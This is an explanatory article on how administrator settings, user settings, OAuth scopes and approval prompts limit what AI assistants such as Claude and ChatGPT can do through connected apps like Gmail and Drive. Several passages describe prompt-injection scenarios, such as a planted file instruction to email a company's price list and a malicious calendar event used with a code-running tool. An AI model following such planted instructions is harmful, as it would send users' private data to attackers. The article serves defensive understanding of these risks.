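# Who controls what AI assistants can do in connected apps: administrator settings, user settings and OAuth grants

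## What stands between an AI assistant and a connected account?

AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google Gemini can read and change data in other services once someone connects an account. An assistant with access to a mailbox can search it and perhaps send from it; one with access to a file store can open documents and sometimes delete them. The link to the outside service is called a connector (or an app, plugin or integration in some products), and each operation a connector offers is called a tool (or an action in ChatGPT's menus). Anthropic's directory entry *Google Drive* lists eleven tools for the connector between Claude and Google's file storage, including `search_files`, `read_file_content`, `share_file` and `trash_file`.

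When people ask an assistant for help, the language model usually picks the tools. Claude's connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, created so that assistants can find and call tools in outside services. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them by itself, based on the conversation. The wording of a request therefore has little effect on what the assistant may do. A series of checks around the model, set by different people, determines that.

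Suppose an employee at a company that uses Gmail and Google Drive asks an assistant to find a client's contract in Drive and email it to the client. The assistant has to make at least three tool calls, using the Drive connector to search for the file and read it, and the Gmail connector to send the message. Each call goes through the checks separately, so the assistant may find and read the contract but fail to send it.

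| Check | Who sets it | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Source permissions | The file's owner and the company's Google administrator | Can this employee open the contract at all? |
| OAuth grant | The employee, or an administrator on the employee's behalf; the service enforces it | Does the grant cover reading files and sending mail? |
| Connector availability | The assistant's maker, an administrator and the employee | Are the Drive and Gmail connectors on for this person? |
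| Tool permission | The connector's developer, then an administrator or the employee | May the assistant send mail, or only search it? |
| Approval prompt | The employee, within limits from an administrator and the maker | Does the assistant ask before it sends? |

### Checks in the outside service

Source permissions are whatever the connected account may see and change. Anthropic says Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so if the employee cannot open the contract in Drive, the assistant cannot open it either. Google's *解决错误* ("Resolve errors"), a guide for developers who build on Drive, gives the same "File not found" message for a file that does not exist and a file that the user has no right to read. An assistant that receives this message may well report that there is no contract when a colleague never shared it.

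People mostly set source permissions with human colleagues in mind, often long before anyone connected an assistant. The employee may be able to open several thousand files, nearly all irrelevant to this client, and source permissions alone would let the assistant open every one.

The OAuth grant can be much narrower. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning their password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the internet's main standards body, gives the example of a printing service that fetches a person's photos from a photo-sharing site. The person signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a separate credential.

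The steps are much the same with an assistant. The assistant sends the employee to Google's consent screen, which lists scopes, or named permissions such as reading files or sending mail. When the employee accepts, Google records the grant and issues an access token, a credential that the assistant attaches to every later request. Google limits each token to the operations and resources in its scopes, so a token for Calendar does not give access to Contacts. If the grant covers Drive but not sending mail, the assistant in the example can find the contract but cannot send mail.

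The service looks at the token each time, not only when the employee first connects. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives a token with too little scope should answer with the error `insufficient_scope` and list the scopes that the operation needs. The assistant then has to obtain a new authorization before it can try again. (Services differ in how finely they cut their scopes and in how a grant ends.)

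Employees do not always give consent themselves. In Microsoft's system, only an administrator can consent to many of the more powerful permissions, as Microsoft explains in its overview of consent, and administrators can consent for the entire organization at once. A company on Google Workspace can also block people from opening Drive files with outside apps, using a control described in Google's *Allow third-party apps for Drive files*. Some companies spare employees the consent screen by using their identity provider, the system (such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID) through which staff sign in to work services. An administrator authorizes the connector once, and according to Anthropic the team gets it automatically at first login.

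### Checks in the assistant

When the assistant makes a call, the order is reversed. The call must first pass the assistant's own checks, and if any of them fails, the assistant sends no request to Google.

The first control is whether a connector is available, which depends on several steps. The assistant's maker decides which connectors to list. On company plans, an administrator then enables some of them, for everybody or for certain roles, and the employee still has to connect an account (Claude's training material for administrators calls these the organization, role and member gates). OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* warns that a plugin may appear as installed while its user still lacks access to the app inside it, the right connected account or the provider's approval. An employee who sees Gmail in a menu may therefore have no working connection to it.

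Next, the connector must have a tool for the action before anyone can allow it. In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation still described Claude's Gmail connector as read-only and listed among its limitations that Claude could not create, send or modify email. In August, Android Authority reported that Claude could now send email. Before that change, no administrator or user setting could have let Claude email the contract through this connector. Afterward, the same connector could send email, which it had not offered when earlier users connected it.

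The developer who decides which tools a connector offers may not be the company that makes the assistant. Anthropic says Google builds and runs the Drive connector that Claude uses. In its directory, Anthropic also warns that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that those tools won't change.

Where a tool exists, an administrator can often allow or block it, and in some products the user can too. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three controls on the assistant's side: role access determines who can use an app, actions determine what the app can do, and permissions determine when ChatGPT asks first.

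The approval prompt asks the user before a tool runs. In the July version of its specification, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. This is only a recommendation, and the protocol lets whoever builds the assistant design the interaction. The current specification also advises builders to show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. For the contract, those inputs would be the recipient's address and whatever the assistant is about to send.

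This seems to me the wrong check to treat as a formality, if one goes by what each check can take into account.

The approval prompt is the only one of the five controls that lets a person compare a particular message with what they meant. The other four apply to a whole account, scope, connector or tool, so if they allow the assistant to send the right contract to the right client, they also allow it to send the wrong contract to a stranger.

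Users can often choose when the approval prompt appears, administrators can narrow that choice, and the assistant's maker applies some rules of its own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review, and ChatGPT may deny some requests without showing a prompt.

An assistant that asks only before risky calls also needs a way to tell which calls are risky. Under MCP, developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive. According to a March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these labels are only hints, and assistants must distrust them when they have no reason to trust the server. A developer can, for example, label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive by default, but assistants vary in how strictly they apply that default.

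### Whole connectors and single tools

Per-app control turns a whole connector on or off, while per-tool control applies to individual tools within it, so an administrator can allow reading but block sending.

In the contract example, if the administrator turns Gmail off, the assistant can still find the contract in Drive, but it can't look up the client's last message or prepare a reply. If the administrator blocks only the sending tool, the assistant can do both, and the employee sends the reply. Anthropic suggests that companies set similar limits, such as letting Claude search and summarize email but not send it, or read files in Drive but not create or edit them. For some apps in ChatGPT, administrators can't control individual actions and can only allow or block the whole app.

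Even permission to use a single tool is fairly broad. Permission to send covers any recipient, and permission to read covers any file the account can open. An administrator also cannot judge a tool well in isolation because of prompt injection, in which the assistant wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in the material they read.

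Suppose that, while looking for the contract, the assistant opens an outside supplier's file that contains an instruction to email the company's price list to a certain address. The employee has permission to open the price list, the grant covers reading files and sending mail, both connectors are on, and the administrator has allowed both tools. The only check that might stop the email is an approval prompt, if one appears and the employee reads it.

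The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar connector and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The risk came from the set of tools in the session, so whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the assistant can do.

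Blocking Gmail's sending tool removes one way for data to leave the connected account. But the Drive connector also lists `share_file`, which, judging by its name, is another, and an administrator who reviews connectors one at a time could easily miss it.

### Why a setting can narrow a grant but not widen it

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* draws two overlapping circles, one for what the user may do and one for what the app may do. The app's effective permission is the overlap. In Microsoft's example, an app holds the permission `Files.Read.All` on behalf of a user named Tom. Although the name suggests access to every file in the organization, the app can read only the files that Tom can already open.

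The assistant's settings add a third circle:

what the assistant can do = source permissions ∩ OAuth grant ∩ tools that the assistant's settings allow

Loosening one of the three controls never allows an action that another one blocks. If an administrator allows the sending tool but the grant has no scope for sending, Gmail refuses the message. The assistant's settings determine whether it makes a request, but the service decides whether to carry it out based on the token and its own records, which don't include those settings. This is why Anthropic says that restricting actions in Claude never gives more access than the source system permits and "only narrows it".

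When an administrator blocks sending in the assistant's settings, the OAuth grant doesn't change. If the token has the scope for sending mail, it keeps that scope, and the assistant's own software is what stops the message. OpenAI says that changing an app permission in ChatGPT neither disconnects the app nor revokes access that the provider has already granted. Someone who stole the token would not have to pass the assistant's checks.

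The employee's own permissions also don't always limit what the assistant can reach. Microsoft distinguishes the delegated permission in Tom's case from an application permission, under which a program acts as itself with no user signed in. As an application permission, `Files.Read.All` gives access to every file in the organization, and only an administrator can consent to it. Similarly, when a company builds its own connector around a shared credential, one login or key that serves several people, Claude can reach whatever that credential can. This may include a contract that the employee could not open in Drive.

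Changing settings in the assistant can lead to a wider grant, but only with a new approval. According to OpenAI, when an administrator enables more Google actions in ChatGPT, ChatGPT requests the scopes those actions need, and Google Workspace checks whether the company trusts the app for them. Without that approval, an action can be enabled in ChatGPT and still fail at Google.

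## What does an OAuth grant allow an agent to do?

An OAuth grant allows an assistant to perform any operation the grant's scopes cover, on anything in the account that the operation can reach, any number of times until the grant ends. The grant is not limited to the task the user had in mind. For example, an employee who connects Gmail so that the assistant can send one contract to one client has given it permission to send any email to anyone from that account.

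### From the consent screen to the tokens

The usual way to obtain a grant is the authorization-code flow. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out the steps for programs that run on a person's computer, and the sequence for web services is similar. For an assistant that wants access to Gmail, it goes like this:

1. The assistant's software generates a long random string called a code verifier, keeps it, and computes a hash of it (a kind of fingerprint).
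2. It opens Google's sign-in page in the employee's browser. The link includes the assistant's ID, the scopes it wants, the hash and an address to return to.
3. The employee signs in and sees the consent screen, which names the assistant and summarizes the scopes.
4. If the employee accepts, Google sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code. If the employee refuses, the assistant receives the error `access_denied`.
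5. The assistant sends the code and the code verifier straight to Google. In return it gets an access token, a list of the scopes the employee granted and, usually, a refresh token.
6. The assistant attaches the access token to each request to Gmail.
7. When the access token expires, the assistant uses the refresh token to get a new one.

Returning a code first keeps the tokens out of the browser. Another program might intercept the code on its way back, but it could not exchange the code for tokens without the code verifier.

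Google accepts an access token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. The token in Google's sample response expires after 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour. A refresh token usually works for much longer. Developers can bind a refresh token to a cryptographic key that stays on one device, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. Even then, Google does not bind the access tokens.

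Connectors that use MCP often need two grants. The assistant gets a token for the connector's server, and that server gets its own token for the service behind it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that, in a subset of 119 servers, 68.1% of those with OAuth work this way, and gives the note-taking service Notion as an example. MCP forbids the server to pass the assistant's token to the service, so what the connector can do in Notion depends on the second grant, which the assistant never holds.

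OAuth is also optional in MCP. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of the 414 MCP servers tested on the open internet had no OAuth. Most servers in the sample required either no credential or a fixed token, so there was no consent screen and no scope to accept. The sample is weak evidence about the connectors that Anthropic or OpenAI list in their own directories.

### Four Gmail scopes

Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail. Four of them show how the permissions overlap:

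| Scope | Search and read | Write drafts | Send | Move to trash | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that needs to look up a client's last message and then send a contract could request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`. The *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, from the email software vendor EmailEngine, lists a similar combination that can read and send messages but can't move them to the trash. The assistant could instead request only `gmail.modify`, which would also let it move messages to the trash.

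Suppose the connector's developer now adds a tool that moves old newsletters to the trash. Google's *Method* page for trashing a message lists only two accepted scopes, `gmail.modify` and `https://mail.google.com/`, and both also allow sending. No combination of Gmail scopes lets the assistant trash messages but not send them, so an administrator who wants that limit has to block the sending tool in the assistant.

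Google's list also has no scope for drafting emails without sending them, because `gmail.compose` covers both. A company that wants the assistant to write replies and the employee to press Send therefore depends entirely on the assistant's tool settings to prevent it from sending. Some products add their own checks. OpenWork Labs' *Move a Gmail message to trash* describes a tool that needs both `gmail.modify` and the user's explicit confirmation, but the confirmation happens in OpenWork's product, and Google doesn't check for it.

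Even `gmail.readonly` covers several tools, because it lets an assistant search mail, open messages and view the account's mail settings. A company could choose `gmail.metadata` to expose headers and labels but not the text of messages. None of these scopes can limit access to one folder, one correspondent or the past month. The closest options are the scopes for add-ons (small programs inside Gmail), which apply only while the user is interacting with the add-on or the add-on is running.

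Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity, which determines how closely it reviews an app before the public can use it. `gmail.readonly` is in the strictest class, "restricted", and `gmail.send` is one class lower. That order makes sense for apps that might copy people's mail, but it is less reassuring for agents, because a message sent to the wrong person may do as much damage as an unwanted read.

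The developer chooses the scope. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counted the scopes that Google publishes for each method (an operation that a program can call). Of the 23,603 methods that need a scope, 46% give the developer a choice of two or more, and one method accepts 73. The employee and the administrator can then accept or refuse the developer's choice, but they can't replace it with a narrower scope that would also work.

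### When users can untick a scope

Whether Google lets users accept some scopes and refuse others depends on which scopes the app requests. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, the consent screen has checkboxes when an app requests two or more scopes beyond the basic sign-in ones (name, email address and profile photo). If an app requests only one scope, the user accepts or refuses the whole request. If it requests the sign-in scopes plus one other, the user first agrees to sign in and then decides on the other scope.

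A developer's choice of scopes affects how much choice the user gets. If an assistant requests `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, the user can allow reading and leave sending unticked. If it requests `gmail.modify` instead, the user has to allow sending in order to allow reading.

Employees can have less choice than people with personal accounts. Users see no checkboxes for apps that have domain-wide delegation, which lets an app act for every user in a company, or for apps that an administrator has marked as trusted. These apps get either all the scopes they requested or none. An administrator who marks an assistant as trusted may therefore remove employees' option to give it read-only access to Gmail.

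If a user unticks a permission, the assistant's software has to work without it. Google tells developers to compare the scopes they received with the ones they requested and to turn off any features that need the missing ones. Developers should ask for the missing scopes again only after the user has clearly tried to use one of those features.

### How MCP clients choose scopes

An assistant may have no information about an unfamiliar MCP server's scopes, so *Authorization*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, includes rules for choosing them. The working draft on the protocol's site still contained these rules at the end of October.

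The assistant, or "client" in the protocol's terms, first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the HTTP status 401 ("Unauthorized"), and its reply should name the scopes that the request needs, such as `files:read`. The client should then request those scopes. If the reply names none, the client should request every scope in the server's published `scopes_supported` list. If there is no such list, the client leaves scopes out of its request, and the authorization server either uses its default scopes or refuses the request.

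The second case could easily produce a broad grant. According to the specification, `scopes_supported` should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but a developer might well take the name literally and list every scope the server supports. If the server also doesn't name scopes in its replies, a client that follows the rules exactly will request the whole list from the start.

Later, the user may ask for something that the token doesn't cover, such as saving a file when the token has only `files:read`. The server then returns an `insufficient_scope` error that lists `files:write`, which starts the protocol's step-up flow. The client adds the new scope to those it requested before, requests authorization for the whole set, and retries the call a few times at most.

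Earlier versions of the specification did not tell clients to add the scopes together. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the API software company WunderGraph, describes the infinite loop that could follow. A client might trade its reading scope for a writing scope, fail the next time it tried to read, trade back, and then fail to write. The July version fixes this by telling clients to combine scopes, but nothing in the flow removes a scope that the assistant used once and has not needed since.

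In MCP, a missing scope triggers step-up, however risky the call is. An assistant whose token already covers deleting files can delete all of them without a step-up. Step-up also does not confirm that a person is still present. In other settings, such as online banking, the term often means a fresh sign-in before a risky payment.

A step-up does not always involve a consent screen. Under the specification, the authorization server interacts with the user "if necessary", and whoever runs the server decides the details. If an administrator has already consented to the wider scope for everyone, or the company's identity provider approves connections in place of its employees, the server could issue the new token without asking the user.

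### Why one consent covers many later calls

Gmail's token check can't detect whether a message is the first or the five hundredth, or whether the user asked for it or a prompt injection caused it. When the token expires, an app with offline access can get a new one while the user is away, without asking them. If an employee consents once in January, the assistant may therefore still be able to send mail overnight in June.

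How long an agent can keep renewing its access varies by service. OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens should expire (Watson, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*). The standard describes them only as "typically long-lasting".

At Google, several events can end a refresh token early:

- **Disuse:** the token stops working after six months of inactivity, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a vendor's summary of Google's rules. An assistant that checks mail every morning will never reach that limit.
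- **A new password:** as Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains, changing the account's password revokes tokens that apps use to access its mail.
- **Too many tokens:** Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each app and cancels the oldest without warning when the app requests another.
- **Testing:** most apps that their developers have not yet released get refresh tokens that last seven days.

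A password change is the only one of these that users would think of as withdrawing consent, and they rarely change a password for that purpose.

A few Google products let users choose to grant access for a limited time, including the Data Portability API, which people use to transfer a copy of their data. Watson, who works at Google, has drafted a standard way for any service to tell an app how long its access lasts. The draft distinguishes between how long the user's permission lasts and how long the app may hold a refresh token without using it.

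In Watson's example, a user allows access for ten days and the service requires the app to refresh at least every seven days. If the app refreshes on day 7, the service reports that the user's permission and the next refresh deadline are both three days away from expiring. If the app first tries to refresh on day 8, it gets an error, even though the user's permission lasts two more days.

MCP clients can't count on getting a refresh token. The authorization server decides whether to issue one, and Model Context Protocol guidance allows it to first check an app's reputation or compare its domain with an approved list. This seems sensible, since apps describe themselves when they register and a malicious app can also ask for long-lived access.

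Users can end a grant by removing the app's access in their Google account settings. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardized a way for apps to revoke their own tokens. Revoking one token may also revoke others under the same grant. For example, when an app revokes an access token with a corresponding refresh token, Google revokes the refresh token too. Turning off a tool in the assistant doesn't end the grant or revoke any tokens.

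### Is it worth starting with narrow scopes?

Google advises developers to request each scope when the user needs it. For example, an app shouldn't request access to a user's calendar until the user presses "Add to Calendar". An assistant that followed this advice would connect to Gmail with `gmail.readonly` and ask for `gmail.send` the first time the user wanted to send an email.

Developers often request more access than their apps appear to need. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) examined third-party apps for Microsoft 365 and found that many requested access across a whole organization, such as permission to read and change its entire staff directory, with no clear connection to the app's purpose. They crawled more than 8,000 apps but found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Most of these were probably not AI assistants, so the problem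 may be better or worse among connectors.

When an assistant asks gradually, choosing a scope for each step without knowing what comes later, it could end up with a larger grant than if it had planned the whole workflow. In Xu's test of 23,448 workflows, choosing step by step still reached the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of them. Xu generated the workflows from Google's published tables, so the result mostly reflects how well Google's scopes fit together. It does not show how often real agents ask for the right scope.

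The advice to ask for as little access as possible does not always identify a single grant. Xu also found that some tasks could be done with any of two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another. This was true of 3.2% of the tasks Xu built from groups of related Google methods and roughly 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data.

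To list account summaries in Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website traffic, a program can use either a read-only scope that covers 73 methods in three services or an editing scope that covers 148 methods in two. I think most people would pick the read-only scope, but it covers a service that the editing scope doesn't, and a company with sensitive data there might prefer the editing scope.

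Xu also gave six leading language models a choice of grants. They picked one of the minimal grants in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of operations and the number of services a grant covers. This is some reason not to leave the choice to the agent.

The main drawback of giving an agent few scopes at first is interruption. Under the MCP specification, servers should name all the scopes for an operation at once, because requesting them one by one makes the user go through several rounds of authorization. Interruptions are worse for an agent that works unattended, since a missing scope can stop an overnight job until someone can grant it in the morning.

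But the user consents only once per scope, however many calls the agent makes. Someone who first asks the agent to read mail, later to send some and eventually to move some to the trash would see three consent screens over the life of the connection. Approving every call separately could mean hundreds of prompts for the same work.

Narrow initial scopes protect people mostly until they first use a feature that needs broader access, and permanently if they never use one. Once a user agrees to let the assistant send messages, the grant is as broad as if the assistant had asked for everything on the first day, and it stays that way.

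A token limited to reading substantially protects someone who connects a mailbox only to search it. If a malicious email contained an instruction to forward a price list, Gmail would reject the request because the token has no scope for sending. At worst, the assistant would open a consent screen requesting permission to send, and a user who read it would have a chance to question why finding an old invoice required that permission. This protection seems worth a couple of extra screens, at least when someone is there to respond to them.

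### Grants that are finer than a scope

Some permissions cover only particular items. The `drive.file` scope lets an app manage specific files in Google Drive. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* shows that the company's reviewers sometimes ask developers to use it instead of broader Drive scopes. Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat product, offers resource-specific consent. Longo and colleagues explain that a person who owns two teams can give an app access to one but not the other.

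These limits don't suit every request. An assistant with only `drive.file` could not search the employee's whole Drive for the contract. The employee would have to find and select the file, which is much of the work they wanted help with.

Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension that became a standard in 2023, can describe an action in more detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant, and another that combines read access to one folder with write access to a single item inside it. The app sends these details as structured data, the user consents to them, and the service enforces them. If Gmail supported such requests, one for the contract might look like this:

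```json
{
  "type": "send_email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "client@example.com",
  "attachment": "contract.pdf"
}
```

Gmail could then refuse to send the contract to anybody else, whatever the assistant's own settings were.

Each service has to define its own request types, and apps have to know what they are. A service can publish the names of the types it supports, but the standard defines no metadata to describe what each type should contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, would add such descriptions and an error message for requests that lack detail. Most of the interest in the standard so far seems to come from banking and electronic signing, the two fields whose needs Lodderstedt and colleagues cite. The July MCP specification doesn't list rich authorization requests among the OAuth standards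 it builds on, so a connector's developer can't assume that an assistant supports them.

Ordinary OAuth already lets an app request an access token with fewer permissions than the user granted when it refreshes its token, without changing the grant. An assistant could use a read-only token while it looks through documents that may contain malicious instructions, and wait until it is about to send something before getting a token that allows sending. This wouldn't stop a thief who had the refresh token, but it would limit what someone could do with a stolen access token, without adding consent screens.

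*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes will never be enough. The paper points out that a scope can permit transfers but can't specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. Rich authorization requests can specify the amount, but then the user has to approve each call separately, and people who get many of these prompts tend to turn on automatic approval. Some values also aren't known yet when the user consents. If someone asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, the permission can't include the amount until Citi reports the balance.

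Their prototype, PAuth, treats the user's written task as the authorization. Each service uses a language model to work out from that task which call to expect. In the example, Chase expects a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance Citi reports, and Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101. On a benchmark created by Sharma and colleagues, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 manipulated calls.

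That score is impressive, but it depends on conditions that few services meet. Every service would need a language model that translates tasks correctly, and users would have to word each task unambiguously and check it before submitting it. The amount of a payment is also easier to derive than the text of an email. A service could probably work out who should receive the contract, but a request for "a friendly reply" doesn't seem to tell it what exact wording to expect.

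*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the present system. It works out which existing scopes contain others, computes a minimal set for the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve it. Services would not have to change, but the agent would still get Gmail's scopes as Google defines them, so an agent that planned only to write a draft would still get permission to send it.

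## What can people with individual accounts restrict?

Someone with a personal account and no administrator can choose which accounts an assistant can access, when it must ask for approval, and when to disconnect it. When people connect an account, some providers let them add related services in the same authorization, and OpenAI advises users to review each service before approving it.

Which account a person connects can matter more than any later setting. An assistant connected to a nearly empty second Google account can't open private files in the main one. If the person shares one Drive folder from the main account with the second, the assistant can work in that folder but nowhere else in the main Drive. This takes some setup and works badly for email, because messages arrive in the main mailbox.

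### ChatGPT's four permission levels

For connected apps, OpenAI describes four levels, though not every account or app offers all of them:

| Level | What ChatGPT does without asking | What happens otherwise | Available as a default for the whole account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | It asks before reading or changing anything | Yes |
| Allow read actions | Reads | It asks before making changes | Yes |
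| Allow low-risk actions | Actions it considers low-risk | It may ask about riskier actions or refuse them | Yes |
| Allow all actions | Any action the app supports | Safety protections can still stop an action | No, only for some apps or connected accounts |

Users can set the default under Settings > Plugins > Permissions, even before connecting an account. Some people see a menu called Apps instead, which may lack this default. Users can also choose a level for one app or one connected account, and that choice replaces the default until they reset it.

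OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* notes that some apps support several accounts. A freelancer who has connected two mailboxes could let ChatGPT read client mail without asking but make it ask every time before opening private mail.

The third place to change a level is the approval prompt. "Allow once" covers only the current action. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current action and later low-risk ones for the same account. "Always allow" covers future supported actions, but OpenAI offers it only for some personal accounts and not for actions that need extra safety review. A user rushing to send one email could therefore approve later actions in that mailbox too.

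None of the four levels blocks a particular action outright. A person who never wants ChatGPT to send mail can choose "Allow read actions" and refuse every request to send. Leaving the permission to send mail unticked on Google's consent screen is a firmer limit, but this is possible only if the scopes the app requests make a checkbox appear.

### Who decides that an action is low-risk?

ChatGPT classifies each action into one of two risk categories under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says the classification takes into account what the app can do, the provider's permissions, any workspace policies and OpenAI's own safety protections. Users can choose how much to allow but can't move an action from one category to the other.

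OpenAI says actions such as creating or editing a file, inviting someone, changing sharing settings, making a purchase and sharing health or financial information may need additional review. These examples cover most of the changes people would ask an assistant to make, so it is hard to predict from them which changes "Allow low-risk actions" permits.

There is a reasonable argument for letting ChatGPT decide when to ask the user before acting. A private calendar reminder and an invitation to two hundred people might use the same tool, and a fixed rule for that tool would interrupt the user for both or for neither. ChatGPT could treat them differently by judging each call separately. But it could judge wrongly, and users can learn when it will ask only by watching what it does.

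"Allow read actions" is easier to understand, and it still requires the user's approval for every change, including changes triggered by a prompt injection.

### Single tools and single conversations in Claude

Claude users can require Claude to ask before each use of a specific connector tool, both in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. With the Drive connector, for instance, a person could set this requirement for `share_file` without changing the setting for `search_files`.

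A tool-by-tool setting gives the user a more predictable boundary than a risk category does, but takes more work. Someone with several connectors would have to go through each one's list and guess from the names which tools could cause trouble. The setting also doesn't distinguish between harmless and harmful uses of a tool such as `share_file`, so the person still has to read the prompt.

Claude also lets users turn each connector on or off within a conversation, under Connectors in the "+" menu. This is useful because, according to Anthropic, Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation when it suits the request, even if the user doesn't name the app.

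Turning connectors off for a conversation can prevent a dangerous combination of tools. Someone who wants a summary of a file from a stranger could leave Gmail off, so that instructions hidden in the file couldn't make the assistant send anything through the Gmail connector. The account stays connected, so the person can use Gmail in the next conversation without signing in again. The main weakness is that few people would probably think to do this each time they use a risky document.

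The "Tool access" setting in the same menu controls how connectors load into a conversation, though it is easy to mistake for a permission. Anthropic suggests the "On demand" option for people with ten or more active connectors because it leaves more room for the conversation.

In 2025, the consumer version of Google Gemini had coarser controls. Each connected app had a switch, but a single Google Workspace switch covered Gmail, Docs and Drive, so a person couldn't use it to let Gemini search mail while keeping it out of Drive. Google may have added finer controls since then.

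### When the assistant works in a browser

An assistant can also use a service through its website, as a person would. The limits on a connector's tools and OAuth scopes don't apply there, because the assistant is using a signed-in browser session. The main restrictions are the ones built into the browser tool.

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension for Anthropic's paid plans, has three modes. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes them as follows:

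- **Manually approve:** Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works through it alone but still asks before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. It needs new permission to leave the plan.
- **Automatically approve:** Claude reviews each action for safety and blocks those it considers unsafe. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about every step.
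- **Skip all approvals:** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no automatic check reviews its actions.

The second mode lets the assistant decide which actions need the user's approval, much like ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting. Anthropic tells users to watch the work closely, or return to manual approval, when it involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

Users can also allow all actions on one website and withdraw that permission later in the extension's settings, which include a history of permissions. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, enter potentially sensitive information or grant authorizations. Granting authorizations presumably includes pressing "Allow" on an OAuth consent screen. Anthropic also prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails and files, and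 users can't lift these bans.

### Dots and Muse, agents that act unprompted

Dots are personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, uses the apps its user connects, and can keep working between conversations. An approval setting matters more for such an agent because its user may not be watching when it chooses its next step.

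A dot doesn't begin with access to everything its owner has connected to ChatGPT. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes a first week with a dot that started with only its own virtual computer and asked for other tools as tasks required them. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced, but this is one reviewer's experience in the first few days, when each request was still new.

Access to files on a person's own computer needs separate permission. Voorhees had to grant it from the Mac itself and could connect only one Mac at a time. That limit was inconvenient for someone with several Macs, but it also prevented the dot from accessing the others.

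OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a dot can do on its own. They can set preferences through the Custom Rules feature, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to some websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, draws on OpenAI's help pages to explain which steps need the user:

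| What the dot wants to do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Open a new website | Approve it, if the setting is "Always ask" |
| Sign in with a saved login | Approve the login once; the dot then stays signed in until the session expires |
| Make a payment or a booking | Approve it; OpenAI says it designed dots to ask first |
| Change a password or transfer money | Take over and do it in person |

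Website access also has an "Always allow" setting, which OpenAI advises against. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States can now buy things inside ChatGPT through its Wallet feature, with their approval. OpenAI permits purchases that Anthropic forbids in Claude in Chrome, and relies on the user to stop bad ones.

Approving a sign-in can give the dot broad access to an account. If a person approves a login from the password manager 1Password, the language model never receives the password, according to Xcelcor. This makes it harder for a malicious page to trick the dot into revealing the password, but it doesn't limit what the dot can do after signing in. A dot signed in to a mail website could in principle press any button there, subject to OpenAI's own checks, so a connector with a narrow scope, such as `gmail.readonly`, is safer where one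 exists.

OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses against prompt injection reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Xcelcor recommends starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm, and checking the dot's Activity view once a week to see the steps it took in each task. A weekly check would be too late to stop a message from being sent, but it could reveal repeated behavior that the user wants to stop.

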